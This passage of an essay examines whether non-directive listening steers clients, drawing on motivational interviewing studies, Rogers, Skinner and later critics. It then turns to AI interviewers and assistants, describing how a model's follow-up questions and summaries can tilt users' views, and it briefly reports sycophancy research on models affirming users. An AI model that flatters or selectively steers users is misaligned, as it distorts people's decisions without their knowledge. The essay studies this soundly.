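| Reflection about continuing to smoke | 16% | 58% | 25% |
| Question about continuing to smoke | 12% | 58% | 30% |
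| Reflection of both sides | 43% | 21% | 36% |
| Question about both sides | 52% | 21% | 27% |
| Affirmation, support and similar | 19% | 3% | 78% |
| Confrontation, warning and similar | 37% | 7% | 56% |

Overall, change talk followed about 31% of the coaches' remarks and sustain talk about 12%. Patients usually took up whichever side the coach had raised. They argued for cigarettes after 58% of the coaches' reflections about smoking, which is the best evidence of this pattern because no coach wanted them to.

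### Why didn't praise produce more change talk?

Affirmation is the response in the table that most resembles a reward. The coach praises a patient's effort or strength, for example by telling her that it took courage to throw her cigarettes away. Yet change talk followed affirmation and similar responses only 19% of the time, well below the average for all responses.

Other studies have also found that praise has little effect on the client's next remark. Dobber, Latour and colleagues (2020), in *Active Ingredients and Mechanisms of Change in Motivational Interviewing for Medication Adherence*, coded 66 sessions with 14 patients who had schizophrenia and had relapsed after they stopped taking their medication. Change talk followed about 70% of reflections and questions about taking medication, but only about 6% of affirmations and similar responses.

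Gosens, de Jonge and colleagues (2026), in *The Language of Change Among Individuals With Mild Intellectual Disability*, studied 35 sessions with four clients who had problems with alcohol or cannabis. Change talk followed 37% of reflections of change talk but only 11% of affirmations and similar responses, which is almost exactly the rate expected by chance. Sustain talk followed 3% of affirmations and similar responses, compared with an expected 6%, so these responses may help keep a client from arguing against change even if they don't get her to argue for it.

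Gosens and colleagues note that some earlier research found more change talk after responses consistent with motivational interviewing. Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers define these responses. Some include reflections and questions, which could produce the whole effect. Gosens and colleagues analysed them separately, as Dobber and colleagues did in both of their studies.

The praise group also mixes different kinds of responses, some of which a patient can answer without mentioning smoking. A patient may only say "Go ahead" when the coach asks permission to offer information, or thank you when she hears that she has done well. In the smoking sessions, warnings and confrontations, which motivational interviewing discourages, came before change talk nearly twice as often as the praise group did. A plausible reason is that a warning is usually about smoking, while praise need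 not be, so the topic of a response seems to matter more than how pleasant it is.

Caracena's distinction between elicitation and reinforcement applies here too. The sequential studies measure elicitation, so a low figure for praise means only that praise is a poor prompt for change talk. Praise could still reinforce change talk, making it more frequent ten minutes or a week later without affecting the next sentence.

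### Staying on the subject

The high figures for reflection have the same limitation, because a client can produce them by being cooperative. In one of Gosens and colleagues' examples, a therapist summed up by saying that the client seemed to want to stop smoking cannabis completely. The client said yes, and the coders reasonably recorded her agreement as a statement of desire to change. But if many of the statements are like this, the figures largely measure how often clients accept what the counselor has just said.

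A client who is completely undecided about smoking might agree with three quarters of her counselor's reflections, whichever side they are on. If the counselor makes 100 reflections about quitting and 50 about continuing, she will respond with 75 statements of change talk and about 38 of sustain talk. A reader of the transcript might think she was leaning toward quitting. If the counselor had reversed the numbers, she would have seemed to lean toward smoking, though in neither case would she have learned anything or changed her mind.

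Another problem is that change talk would often follow coaches' reflections even if the reflections had no effect. A patient who is listing her reasons to quit will probably give another one whatever the coach says, and coaches tend to reflect change talk while patients are producing it. The Michigan State researchers dealt with this better by comparing what followed approach and avoidance of the *same* kind of remark, while the sequential figures for motivational interviewing pool the coaches' reflections regardless of what came before them.

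A better analysis would take each piece of change talk and compare what followed when the coach reflected it with what followed when he only murmured. To detect reinforcement as well, the analyst could check whether patients replied to neutral responses with more change talk as the session went on. If they did, the coach's earlier choices might have had a lasting effect, though the patients might also have been persuading themselves without much help.

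### From talk to behaviour

The second link in the chain, from change talk to behaviour, is open to a similar objection. Gosens and colleagues cite meta-analyses by Magill and colleagues that support both links, showing that counselors' skills in motivational interviewing correlate with what clients say, and that what clients say correlates with whether they change. They also cite individual studies in which people who produced more change talk later used less alcohol or drugs, and people who produced more sustain talk used more.

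Associations of this kind can't establish causation, although Gosens and colleagues describe this evidence as causal. Someone who has almost decided to stop drinking will talk about stopping and will also be more likely to stop, so her change talk would predict her behaviour without causing it.

Studies of whole treatments avoid part of this problem by comparing people who received motivational interviewing with people who did not. Dobber and colleagues' smoking paper cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which people who received motivational interviewing were 26% more likely to quit than people who received brief advice or usual care (95% confidence interval 16% to 36%). The method seems to help modestly. We can't tell from this comparison whether selective reflection is the reason, because the counselors also gave people empathy, information and more of their time.

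### Counseling without a preferred outcome

If selective listening can influence a client's decision, counselors need a way to avoid it when the decision should be left to the client. Miller uses the term "equipoise" for the deliberate choice not to favour any option. For example, he thinks a counselor should not influence a client who wants help deciding whether to have children, but could easily favour one answer without noticing. By contrast, he does not want to be neutral about a man injecting heroin mixed with methamphetamine.

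For the cases in between, Miller likes a test proposed by his colleague Terri Moyers. She asks counselors to imagine a waitress who is on her feet ten hours a day and whose taxes help pay their salaries, and to consider whether the waitress would be happy for a counselor to sit there with no opinion about a drunk driver. The test wouldn't settle every case, but a counselor who uses it has to choose between steering and not steering.

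Miller thinks a counselor who chooses not to steer the client must plan how to avoid it. In his view, client-centered counselors don't pursue a particular outcome, but they don't take deliberate steps to avoid steering toward one either. He takes Truax's study of Rogers as a sign that intending not to steer isn't enough. He recommends a decisional balance, in which the counselor gives the same attention to the advantages and disadvantages of each option. This includes balancing the counselor's questions, requests for more detail, affirmations, reflections and choice of what to summarize, since any of these could tip the client one way.

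The counselor is quite active when he does this. If a client talks only about how much she would love a baby, he has to ask what worries her about having one. Rogers might have objected that the counselor is setting the agenda. But if the counselor followed her enthusiasm instead, she would spend the hour arguing for a child, and by Miller's reasoning that might make her more inclined to have one. Rogers and Miller would disagree about which approach left her freer to decide.

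A two-sided reflection doesn't guarantee balance either. "You'd miss your freedom, but you've always wanted a family" ends on the family, and the client may well respond to the half she heard last. A counselor who always put the reasons against having children first could believe he was being fair and still lead the client to talk more about wanting a family.

The smoking sessions show how hard it is to check for steering by counting. The coaches, who wanted their patients to quit, made 1,154 reflections about quitting (68%) and 542 about continuing to smoke. The patients made 3,234 statements in favour of quitting, or change talk (71%), and 1,308 in favour of smoking, or sustain talk. The coaches therefore reflected the two sides in almost the same proportion as the patients raised them, and from those totals alone, an analyst who didn't know the coaches' purpose might have called the coaches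 neutral.

The coaches may have steered mainly through their questions, or through which reasons they chose to explore. The patients may also have been so keen to quit already that little steering was needed. The patients' own proportion is not a reliable standard of neutrality, because the coaches had been influencing it from the first session. When coaches asked about both sides at once, 71% of the answers that took a side favoured quitting, the same as in the sessions as a whole. This could mean that two-sided questions let patients express their real leanings, or that weeks of coaching had already shaped those leanings.

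Miller (2012), in *Comments on “MI in Equipoise”*, says he doesn't know how a counselor could tell that he had succeeded in not steering the client. The client's failure to decide can't be the test, since she came for help with a decision, and Miller would hope that she reaches one and no longer feels torn. He mentions Allan Zuckoff's work on organ donation as a good example. Suppose a man considering giving a kidney to his brother decides to donate and feels at peace with it. He would feel the same peace whether the counselor had helped him find out what he wanted or had tipped him toward donating so gently that he felt no pressure.

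Comparing many prospective donors might reveal more than studying one. If a clinic assigned them to counselors at random, and one counselor's clients agreed to donate a kidney far more often than another's, at least one of the counselors was probably influencing them. Equal rates could mean that the counselors were neutral, or that they all admired donors and influenced their clients to a similar degree.

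## Can any listening be non-directive?

Miller couldn't say how a counselor would know that he had not steered a client. The question is hard partly because "not steering" can mean several things. A counselor may mean that he wasn't trying to push the client anywhere, that he responded the same way to everything she said, or that she would have said the same things to anyone. He may also mean only that he did nothing she would object to if she knew about it.

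In *La evolucion historica del paradigma de Carl Rogers*, Germain Lietaer, a Belgian client-centered therapist, notes that thinkers from other schools often treat these claims as one, arguing that non-directive therapy can't exist because nobody can avoid influencing a client. Their premise is probably true, but it rules out only one of the four senses in the table.

| Sense of "non-directive" | What would count against it | Evidence so far |
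|---|---|---|
| No intention to steer | The listener has an aim for the speaker and acts on it | Recordings show it only indirectly |
| No contingent response | He responds differently to different kinds of statement | Truax found this with Rogers, and the Michigan State students found it with other therapists |
| No effect on what the speaker says | She says something different because of how he listens | Experiments found effects from murmurs and paraphrases |
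| No result the speaker would reject | She disowns the result on learning how it came about | The session studies didn't ask clients |

A listener can meet some of these standards and fail others. Suppose a man talks to his sister about whether to leave the army. She hopes he will leave, but she thinks the decision is his and tries to keep her hopes to herself. Her face brightens whenever he mentions civilian life, and he begins to talk about it more. She does not intend to steer him, but her responses are contingent on what he says, and they affect what he talks about. If he found out, he might laugh and say he would have left anyway, or he might feel that she had cheated him of a fair hearing.

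The coaches in the Dutch smoking study, by contrast, meant to steer their patients. But a patient who had asked for help giving up cigarettes would hardly object on learning that the coach had encouraged her to talk about giving up. So influence that a speaker would accept can still be directive in the everyday sense.

Rogers said he did not intend to steer his clients, and unconditional positive regard committed him to accepting every kind of statement equally. But he never claimed that his listening had no effect. His *Implications of Recent Advances in Prediction and Control of Behavior* describes psychology as becoming an "if-then" science, which discovers that certain behaviours predictably follow from certain conditions. His own theory of therapy has this form, since it predicts that a client will change if the therapist offers three attitudes. Evidence that clients changed because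 of how Rogers listened would therefore confirm something he believed.

A listener who responded with equal warmth to everything would still influence the client. Frankel, Rachlin and Yip-Bannicq (2012), in *How nondirective therapy directs*, argue that a therapist's unconditional regard may conflict with the client's conditional regard for himself, leading him to restructure his story. For example, a man who despises himself for failing exams might tell his therapist about the latest failure and get the same warmth as when he passed. Without favouring anything the man said, the therapist has contradicted his belief that people who fail deserve contempt. The evidence from Rogers' sessions therefore counts most heavily against the claim that his responses did not depend on what clients said.

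### Why a listener has to select

There is also a more general argument that contingent responses are unavoidable, whoever the therapist is. Because a reflection is nearly always shorter than what the client said, the therapist has to leave something out. What he keeps affects what the client talks about next, so even an accurate reflection influences the direction of the conversation.

Conversation analysts, who study recorded talk line by line, call such restatements formulations. Heritage and Watson (1979), in *Formulations as conversational objects*, drew attention to how people restate what they have been saying during a conversation. A formulation usually keeps part of what was said, drops part of it and changes part of it. Suppose a client says his brother is selling the boat they built with their father and didn't ask him first. The client says he told his brother it was fine, then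 lay awake all night. The therapist answers, "It hurt that he didn't ask you." The reply keeps the brother's failure to ask. It drops the boat, the father and the client's claim that it was fine, and it turns a sleepless night into hurt. If the client says yes, the two of them have agreed that he was hurt, and they may never discuss why he told his brother it was fine.

Therapists have to select which of a client's statements to reflect, but this doesn't show that every therapist favours one kind of statement. If a client makes six points and the therapist has room for two, he can choose among 15 pairs, and any of the 15 replies could be accurate. A therapist who chose two points at random would still be selecting, but each point would have a one-in-three chance of being chosen, so over a long therapy he would reflect every kind of statement at about the same rate.

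A therapist who responded to one in three of a client's remarks, chosen at random, would miss the most important one two times in three. A useful listener needs some rule for choosing, such as taking up whatever is new, clear or painful. If insights tend to be clearer than complaints, a therapist who takes up clear remarks will take up more insights, even if he has no preference for insight. This suggests that a good listener's responses depend on some feature of what the client says, but it doesn't show how strongly they depend on it or whether the client would mind.

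Therapists can't avoid directing clients simply by reflecting less. In a 2024 article for the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, an editor of a handbook of person-centered therapy points out that one client may associate silence with abandonment or even punishment, while another may find it excruciating when a therapist's empathy brings her too close to her pain. The same behaviour can therefore steer two clients in different directions.

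Fitzgerald and Leudar (2013), in *On the use of formulations in person-centred, solution-focused short-term psychotherapy*, found that therapists used formulations to guide clients to think in ways conducive to change. They describe formulations as one of a therapist's most useful tools, and say that therapists who claim to be non-directive still influence clients subtly. However, the therapy they studied was solution-focused as well as person-centered, so their finding is weaker evidence about a therapist who wants only to understand.

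### Can the therapist follow the client's own emphasis?

One could reply that the therapist needn't choose what to reflect by his own standards, because the client shows him what matters to her. If she spends most of her time on her father, he reflects what she says about her father, and so follows her choice.

This works better than choosing by the therapist's own interests, but it can still exaggerate what the client feels. The client whose sister wants her to move home and look after their father might, left to herself, spend 60% of her remarks on her duty to him and 40% on her new life in the city. Suppose she makes five remarks between reflections, and each is equally likely to follow that split or to continue the subject the therapist last reflected. On average, 80% of her remarks will then concern duty after he reflects duty, and 30% will after he reflects the city.

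One way to follow her emphasis is to reflect whichever subject most of the five remarks were about. If his last reflection was about duty, there is then a 94.2% chance that his next one will be too. If his last was about the city, there is a 16.3% chance that he will switch to duty. In the long run, the share of his reflections that concern duty, $x$, satisfies

$$x = 0.942x + 0.163(1-x),$$

which gives about 74%. The share of her remarks that concern duty settles at

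$$0.5 \times 60\% + 0.5 \times 74\% = 67\%.$$

He has followed her emphasis faithfully every time, yet she now sounds more dutiful than she is. She leans slightly toward duty, so he reflects it in most exchanges, and each reflection encourages her to say more about it. If she were harder to influence, the distortion would be smaller. Duty would take up 62% of what she said if only one remark in five continued his subject.

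Another therapist might reflect one of her five remarks at random. In the same model, he would reflect duty 60% of the time, and 60% of her remarks would still be about duty. This fits King's experiment, in which the balance between students' favourable and unfavourable remarks barely changed when he reflected both kinds. A therapist who wants to leave the balance alone would therefore reflect the weaker side in proportion to how often it appears, rather than sum up her main point every time.

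That solution assumes that the therapist can tell what the client is emphasising. A man might talk angrily for five minutes about his car insurance and then mention in one quiet sentence that his mother is ill. Most therapists would think that his mother mattered more. They may well be right, and he may be grateful that somebody noticed. But when length, loudness and tone point to different subjects, the therapist has to decide which one matters more.

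Rogers selected by more than emphasis. Lietaer quotes a 1970 passage about encounter groups in which Rogers admitted that he listened selectively and said that people could call him directive for it if they liked. He was much less interested in the details of a man's quarrel with his wife than in what the quarrel meant to the man now and the feelings it stirred up. If the man cared most about the details, Rogers would have been following his own idea of what was important.

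### Rogers and Skinner on control

In September 1956, the year of Murray's monograph, Rogers and B. F. Skinner debated the control of human behaviour at a meeting of the American Psychological Association in Chicago. They disagreed about whether a therapist who gives up control leaves the client any freer. *Science* published their exchange that November as *Some Issues Concerning the Control of Human Behavior* (Rogers and Skinner, 1956).

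Skinner thought that everyone controls other people and is controlled by them. Dooley explains in *Kuhn and Psychology* that Skinner saw coercion and persuasion as the same kind of technique, differing only in how effective or conspicuous they are. People approve of the gentler techniques because these preserve an illusion of choice. In Skinner's view, when a therapist gives up control, it passes to other forces in the client's world, such as family, employers and money, rather than to the client's "self".

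A therapist who tries not to influence a client can end up helping whoever is pressing her hardest. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go back to a husband who telephones her every evening and tells her that she can't cope alone. If her therapist carefully avoids influencing her, she will hear only her husband's side of the argument. The therapist can truthfully say that he didn't steer her, but his restraint has helped her husband.

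Rogers agreed with Skinner that behaviour, examined scientifically, is best understood as the result of earlier causes. But he thought the experience of responsible choice was an equally prominent fact, and that a psychologist who denied it was ignoring evidence. He also argued that people can't settle the purposes of science by scientific means. An engineer can find the best way to build a bridge, but somebody first has to decide that they want one. Similarly, researchers could compare methods of controlling behaviour without being able to show that anybody ought to use them.

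Rogers then appealed to results, saying that clients whose therapists controlled them became submissive, conforming and rigid, while clients whose therapists refused to do so became free, creative and open. If he was right, the therapist's restraint makes a difference even though everything the client does has causes, and leaving a woman to weigh her husband's calls for herself is very different from telling her to go back.

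But if refusing to control people reliably makes them independent, a therapist can use the refusal as a technique for producing independent people, and Skinner could call that a successful method of control. Rogers' best answer is that the therapist makes the client better able to choose without deciding what she will choose. This answer works for a decision about marriage, but less well for values, because a client might have preferred to remain loyal and obedient, and nobody asked her whether she wanted to become independent.

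Neither Rogers nor Skinner had strong evidence about what clients really choose. Rogers relied on therapy cases, and Skinner asked how anyone could know that these clients were directing themselves. Rogers had given a reason for this doubt in his own writing on prediction and control. He described people who went along with a judgment and had "a real belief" in their false reports, so people can sincerely feel that an opinion is theirs after someone else has produced it.

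Skinner's position had its own weakness, which was that no client's behaviour could prove him wrong. He said that when others showed him apparent cases of free choice, he looked for other possible reinforcements. Someone who does this can always suppose that there is a cause he hasn't found yet. Dooley concludes that each man judged the evidence by standards the other rejected. The two men debated again in 1962, and G. A. Gladstein, who introduces the recordings in Integral Life's *A Dialogue on Education and Control*, considers that dialogue their most thorough exploration of the disagreement.

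### What if the client wants direction?

Skinner attacked non-directive therapy as an outsider, but Rogers' followers also disagreed about it. In 1989 David Cain argued that insisting on non-directiveness contradicts the reason for being non-directive. *非指示性に関するCainとGrantの論争* (中田, 今林 and colleagues, 2015), a Japanese review, sets out his argument and the exchange that followed.

Cain began with the client-centered belief that clients are the best judges of what helps them. People learn in different ways, and some do better with information, exercises or a frank opinion. A therapist who responds to everyone in the same non-directive manner ignores some clients' judgment about what they need. Such a client may also assume that the therapist, as the expert, has decided that this is the proper way to change, and so follow it as a rule, even though the therapist meant to give her freedom.

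Cain compared therapy to tennis lessons. A coach could stand back and encourage a pupil to try different forehands, and the pupil might improve. But if the pupil says she learns best by watching, a coach who centred the lesson on her would show her the stroke.

Barry Grant replied in 1990 that Cain had described only one kind of non-directiveness, the instrumental kind. An instrumentally non-directive therapist avoids steering clients because this restraint helps them grow, and does something else when it stops helping. Grant objected that the therapist then decides what growth is, whether it is happening and when the client needs something different. This gives the therapist back much of the authority that Rogers wanted therapists to give up.

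Grant preferred what he called principled non-directiveness, in which the therapist avoids steering the client because he respects the client's right to direct his own life. The therapist doesn't try to produce any result, even insight or self-acceptance. He offers understanding and acceptance and hopes the client will use them. Grant thought this attitude was always right and compared it to love.

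Grant accepted that a principled therapist may sometimes be very directive, since respecting a client who asks for advice can mean giving it. But his tennis coach would not teach a pupil just because she asked him to. He would give whatever response he thought best, and would tell her if he knew no method or was unsure of it. Cain's coach would show her the stroke because that was how she learned. If a client hadn't asked for anything but Cain thought an exercise might suit her, he would offer it as an option. Grant's therapist doesn't assess clients' needs or learning styles, so he would not offer it on the ground that she needed it.

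In his rejoinder, Cain said Grant was only assuming that clients experience non-directiveness as respect. Many do, but others told Cain it felt unproductive or uncaring. He thought more than half of those who leave client-centered therapy do so because the method doesn't suit them, though he had no count to support this impression.

Cain also described a client, Linda, who lost interest in men as soon as marriage became a possibility. She had no boyfriend, so the conversation stalled. When he asked what she wanted, she said she wanted to assess her relationships, learn to express her feelings and understand how she made decisions. They planned an activity together, and she preferred this to sitting still and looking inward. The case supports Cain's claim that some clients want more than reflection, but a client who feels grateful for an exercise may be trying to please the therapist who suggested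 it.

中田 and colleagues found Cain clearer and more persuasive and had trouble following some of Grant's logic, but admired what he was defending. They compared the therapist Grant describes to Ryōkan, an Edo-period monk who stayed beside a poor village child in his sadness and simply wept.

Truax's findings matter differently to Cain and Grant. The case Truax studied was a success, so Cain could say that favouring clear and searching talk had suited that client. Grant couldn't use this defence, because he doesn't judge non-directiveness by its results. If Rogers responded better to some of the client's remarks than to others, he was influencing her account of her own life, and respect for her as its author gives him a reason to stop. The findings don't refute Grant's principle, since people can fall short of a sound moral principle, but they do suggest that a therapist may do so without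 noticing.

### Kahn and the biased therapist

In *A critique of nondirectivity in the person-centered approach*, Edwin Kahn (1999) drew a more sweeping conclusion from therapists' failures, arguing that no therapist can be consistently non-directive because nobody can get rid of personal and theoretical biases. He also thought that the concept concentrates on the client's psychology, although the therapist and client affect each other. He suggested that therapists think about their own fallibility instead. A therapist who expects to be wrong and respects the client's autonomy could respond more flexibly and use a variety of methods.

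In *The Intersubjective Perspective and the Client Centered Approach*, Kahn (1999) concluded that well-trained client-centered therapists do reflect on how their subjectivity influences the client. He objected to the concept of non-directiveness, which he thought described their work badly.

Jerold Bozarth, Lisbeth Sommerbeck, and Tony Merry writing with Barbara Brodley responded to Kahn, and he answered them in 2002. BACP's article cites other writings by three of the four that contain a strong defence. Brodley expected a non-directive therapist to influence clients by freeing them to find their own ways of changing. Bozarth separated the non-directive attitude from any particular set of responses. On this view, Kahn's argument shows only that therapists make mistakes, which nobody had denied. We are all a little dishonest at times, but we don't conclude that honesty is an impossible concept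 or that everyone is equally honest.

Sommerbeck's argument uses Kahn's point about fallibility against therapists who intervene. She held that each client is unpredictable, so a therapist can't know what will help a particular one. She called relying on what helps the average client the "expert's mistake". A fallible therapist would then have more reason to keep following the client instead of intervening. Cain could answer that following is also a method, and that the therapist is equally fallible about whether it will help.

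Fallibility also can't fully replace non-directiveness, because a therapist needs to know what would count as a mistake. If his recordings show that he brightens whenever clients talk about leaving their jobs, that is a mistake only if he shouldn't be encouraging them to leave. Kahn could say that the standard is respect for autonomy, but then he is asking the therapist not to steer, which is close to what the people he criticised were asking.

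Kahn's argument about theoretical bias is stronger. The errors a therapist makes on off days may go in different directions and cancel out, but a therapist whose training taught him that feelings matter more than facts will lean the same way with every client throughout his career.

### Directing the process and leaving the content alone

Lietaer and other experiential therapists accept without apology that they lean this way. Experiential therapy grew out of client-centered therapy, largely through Rogers' colleague Eugene Gendlin, and its therapists actively help clients attend to what they are feeling at the moment. Lietaer says that most client-centered therapists lost their fear of being directive between 1955 and 1962, partly because working with people with schizophrenia led them to ask what a therapist should do as well as what to avoid.

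Lietaer distinguishes directing the process from directing the content. A therapist directs the process when he encourages a client to move from telling stories to saying what they mean to her. He directs the content when he encourages her to feel one thing rather than another. Lietaer thinks client-centered therapists do direct the process, but should be equally welcoming of any feeling the client reaches.

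He uses this distinction to answer Murray and Truax. In his reading, Rogers responded with more empathy or acceptance when clients explored themselves more deeply, not when they were more positive or less anxious. This fits Truax's results well but Murray's less well, because the independence that Bryan's counselor seems to have encouraged is a matter of content.

Lietaer concedes that the distinction is not always clear. Rogers came to admire people who valued independence and self-realisation more than solidarity and dependence on others. A therapist with that ideal will find it hard to welcome a client's wish to do as her family tells her. Lietaer also mentions psychoanalytic and existential therapists who commented on excerpts from three client-centered therapies with people with schizophrenia. Nearly all of these therapists thought the process somehow avoided the patients' hostile feelings.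 They may have expected more hostility than was there, but the Michigan State researchers also found therapists who responded to hostility less readily than to dependency.

A therapist with no ideal can still affect the content by directing the process. Suppose a farmer is wondering whether to sell his land, and makes 100 remarks in favour of selling and 100 in favour of keeping it. His reasons for selling are mostly practical, like debt and a bad knee, while his reasons for keeping it are mostly about what the land means to him. The therapist doesn't care what the farmer decides, but reflects 70% of his remarks about feelings and 20% of his practical ones, and so reflects more of the remarks in favour of keeping the land.

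| | Remarks about feelings | Practical remarks | Remarks reflected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling | 30 | 70 | 35 |
| Keeping the land | 80 | 20 | 60 |

The farmer has argued equally for both sides, but 63% of the therapist's reflections are about keeping the land. If reflection affects the farmer as it affected King's students, he will talk more about keeping the land as the therapy goes on. The therapist could check his record, see that he had treated every feeling alike, and conclude that he had not influenced what the farmer talked about.

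A listener's preference for feelings won't favour either side of a decision if both involve about the same mixture of feelings and practical matters. It will matter most in decisions about money, work or medical treatment, where most of the practical matters are often on one side and most of the feelings on the other.

Other client-centered therapists reject the distinction for a different reason. Brodley argued that Gendlin's approach isn't client-centered therapy. According to 中田 (2016), in *古典的クライエント中心学派（Classical Client-Centered Therapy）がGendlinを認めない論理から学ぶ*, she thought it differs both in its basic ideas and in what the therapist says. In an editorial in ADPCA's *The Person-Centered Journal* (2026), Matthew Parsons and Yiyi Yee Liu object to the popular formula that the client is the expert in her life and the therapist is the expert in therapy, which is very close to Lietaer's view of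 the therapist as an expert on the process. Parsons and Liu see a constant pull on therapists to take authority, which clients strengthen when they expect psychological expertise.

Lietaer replies that the manner of an intervention matters more than whether it concerns process or content. A therapist shouldn't impose anything, and should keep checking their responses against the client's experience. He quotes Gendlin, who gave his opinion briefly when a client asked for it, showed how he had reached it, and added that it probably wouldn't fit because the client was a different person. Gendlin then returned to the client's own line of thought.

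This openness is an advantage over the silent preferences Skinner described, because a client can argue with an opinion she has heard. But it protects her only from influence that she or the therapist has noticed. Gendlin could invite a client to disagree with his opinion, but if he didn't realise that he had left some of her remarks unanswered, he couldn't invite her to object to that.

### Is an attitude enough?

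Recent defenders of non-directiveness mostly define it as an attitude. BACP's article describes a therapist who trusts the client's agency, autonomy and capacity to grow. It doesn't tie the attitude to any set of responses. It quotes Kathryn Moon and Bert Rice, who wrote in 2012 that two people in a relationship will always influence each other. In their account, a non-directive therapist intends to refrain from influence "in the service of any therapist agenda for the client".

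Liu goes further in the same 2026 issue of the journal, arguing that non-directiveness is justified whether or not it works. She uses the sociologist Max Weber's distinction between doing something for what it brings and doing it for its own sake. During her first internship, supervisors wanted to know what goal her empathy served, and she wondered why understanding someone wasn't reason enough. She now thinks non-directive therapy may be the only fully ethical way of being with another person. Her argument follows Grant's, and no outcome study could refute it.

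Defining non-directiveness as an attitude answers some of the evidence. Experiments in which murmurs and paraphrases change what people say don't count against a therapist who admits that he influences clients. The uneven responses that Truax measured don't prove that Rogers had an agenda either, because they could have been unintentional. "Directive" usually implies a purpose, so it would be strange to call a therapist directive because he understands clear sentences better than muddled ones.

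Defining non-directiveness by the therapist's attitude becomes a problem when a therapist uses it to reassure people that nobody has steered them. A client who decides to leave her husband after a year of therapy mainly wants to know whether she would have decided the same thing with someone who listened differently. Even a perfectly non-directive attitude doesn't answer that question, because her therapist could have swayed her decision without knowing it.

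Some versions of the definition also make the attitude impossible to test from recordings. Grant allowed that a therapist might express it by giving unsolicited advice, if it came spontaneously from someone who had absorbed the attitude through long discipline. He mentioned the Buddhist saying that whatever an enlightened person does is right, but added that therapists are far from perfect and should keep to the ordinary virtues. If advice, silence and reflection can all express the attitude, no recording can show that a therapist lacks it, and we would need some other way to tell which therapists had absorbed it.

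But an attitude can have observable consequences. According to BACP's article, the therapist intends to put aside biases and respond to all of the client's experiences equally. Truax's method can measure whether a therapist succeeds in this, though not whether he is trying. Researchers could also show a therapist her own figures, for example that she follows up on 80% of a client's remarks about leaving her husband but only 40% of her remarks about staying. A therapist with no agenda should be troubled by this difference and try to reduce it. Defending it on the grounds that leaving is obviously the healthier choice would reveal an agenda.

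A larger study could ask therapists to write down privately, after the first session, what they would like each client to do. If these hopes predicted which of the client's remarks the therapists took up over the following months, their preferences would be influencing their responses despite their intentions. If they did not, defenders of the non-directive attitude would have much better evidence than they have now.

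The client is best placed to object. BACP's article holds that how the client experiences the therapist's attitude matters more than what the therapist does, and it draws on a research interview in which one of the author's own clients described being in therapy with her. Asking clients is sensible, but one client whom the therapist chose to write about is weak evidence about clients in general. A client can also describe only the influence she noticed. To find out whether she would reject the rest, someone would have to show her the figures and ask whether she still stood by her decision.

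If she said no, her answer would be informative. A yes would be harder to interpret, because people like to think they decided well, and she might defend the divorce for that reason alone. Therapy may also have changed the standards by which she judges it. A woman who has learned over two years to prize her independence will probably approve of a therapist who encouraged it, though that encouragement might have horrified her at the start. It would help to ask her at the first session what kinds of influence she would accept, and to record her answer.

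## How AI systems respond when they draw out views

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a client-centered therapist. He chose this role because such a therapist can keep a conversation going while appearing to know almost nothing about the world. ELIZA searched what a person typed for keywords, which Weizenbaum had ranked, and built its reply around the highest-ranked one. If someone typed that her mother had bought a computer, the reply was a question about computers that didn't mention her mother. ELIZA therefore responded selectively, using a rule that was the same for every user and that anyone could read.

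Newer systems use large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers give these models further training and general instructions rather than a list of remarks to follow up on, so they have to observe a model to find out which remarks it follows up on, much as Truax did with Rogers.

### Interviewers, counselors and assistants

Researchers use some of these systems to interview people. *AInterviewer* (2026) describes a platform where the researcher writes a guide that sets the interview's structure and how the model may adjust it. The AI company Anthropic built Anthropic Interviewer on its model Claude and tested it on 1,250 professionals, who each spent 10 to 15 minutes answering questions about AI in their work (Anthropic, 2025). In a later study, the company used the tool to interview almost 81,000 people in 159 countries.

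Guven, Gårdhus and Bjerre-Nielsen (2026), in *Can AI interview?*, compared AI and human interviewers in text chats. The interviews took about the same time, but the AI interviewers asked more than twice as many questions, and people wrote roughly 65% more in reply. With each follow-up question, an interviewer chooses what the person should say more about, so asking more questions gives it more chances to steer. The study compared how much people wrote and how relevant and specific it was. These measures don't show whether the AI followed up some opinions more readily than others.

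Developers of counseling chatbots usually aim for a particular outcome, such as getting smokers to quit. General assistants like ChatGPT have no set topic, and people use them to think through anything from a quarrel to a mortgage.

### Where a model can be selective

Suppose a teacher asks an assistant to help her decide whether to leave teaching, and not to give its own opinion. She mentions the marking, her pension, and a boy who finally learned to read. The assistant can ask about the marking or about the boy. It can call one remark an important insight and respond to another with only a plain question. It can also write a summary that leaves out some of her points. If she sends that summary to her husband, the two of them may never discuss what it left out.

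Kumar, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Generation of Backward-Looking Complex Reflections for a Motivational Interviewing–Based Smoking Cessation Chatbot*, give an example of the reflections they wanted from their chatbot, MIBot. A smoker says that smoking relieves his stress and keeps him connected to his friends, but that it gives him bad breath and he would like to smoke less. The reflection is that smoking less might help with the bad breath. This is accurate and even helpful, but it leaves out both things he likes about smoking.

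A text chatbot replies to a whole message at once, so it can't murmur while someone is still talking, as Greenspoon did after plural nouns. Everything it does to encourage or discourage the user is in the transcript. This makes its selectivity easier to study than that of a therapist, whose tone of voice and nods may be missing from the record.

An AI interviewer's instructions can also affect what it follows up. *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (2025) compares giving a model instructions and examples of ideal behaviour to training a human interviewer. Anthropic's instructions to its interviewer included the research goals and hypotheses about each group of professionals. The goal for scientists mentioned "barriers to adoption", which implies that people would normally move towards using more AI. An interviewer with that goal could easily ask a chemist what stops her from using AI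 more without ever asking whether she would like to use it less.

When the professionals described their own use of AI, 65% said it mainly worked alongside them and 35% said it mainly did tasks for them. In Anthropic's separate analysis of conversations with Claude, the split was 47% to 49%. Anthropic suggests several explanations, including differences between the two samples and people misjudging their own habits. The interviewer's questions could be another explanation. A hundred human interviewers would each have their own leanings, some of which would cancel out, but a leaning in one model will affect all 1,250 interviews in the same direction.

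The wording of a clarifying question can change the answer. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a review of AI voice interviewers, mentions people who answer "Liberal" when the choices are "Somewhat Liberal" and "Very Liberal". An interviewer can ask which of the two they mean. If it asks "So, somewhat liberal?" instead, some people will probably say yes to be agreeable. The review found the evidence on the quality of AI follow-up questions inconclusive.

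### What happens when a model takes the user's side

Most experiments on selective AI responses are about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate or its advice worse. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did.

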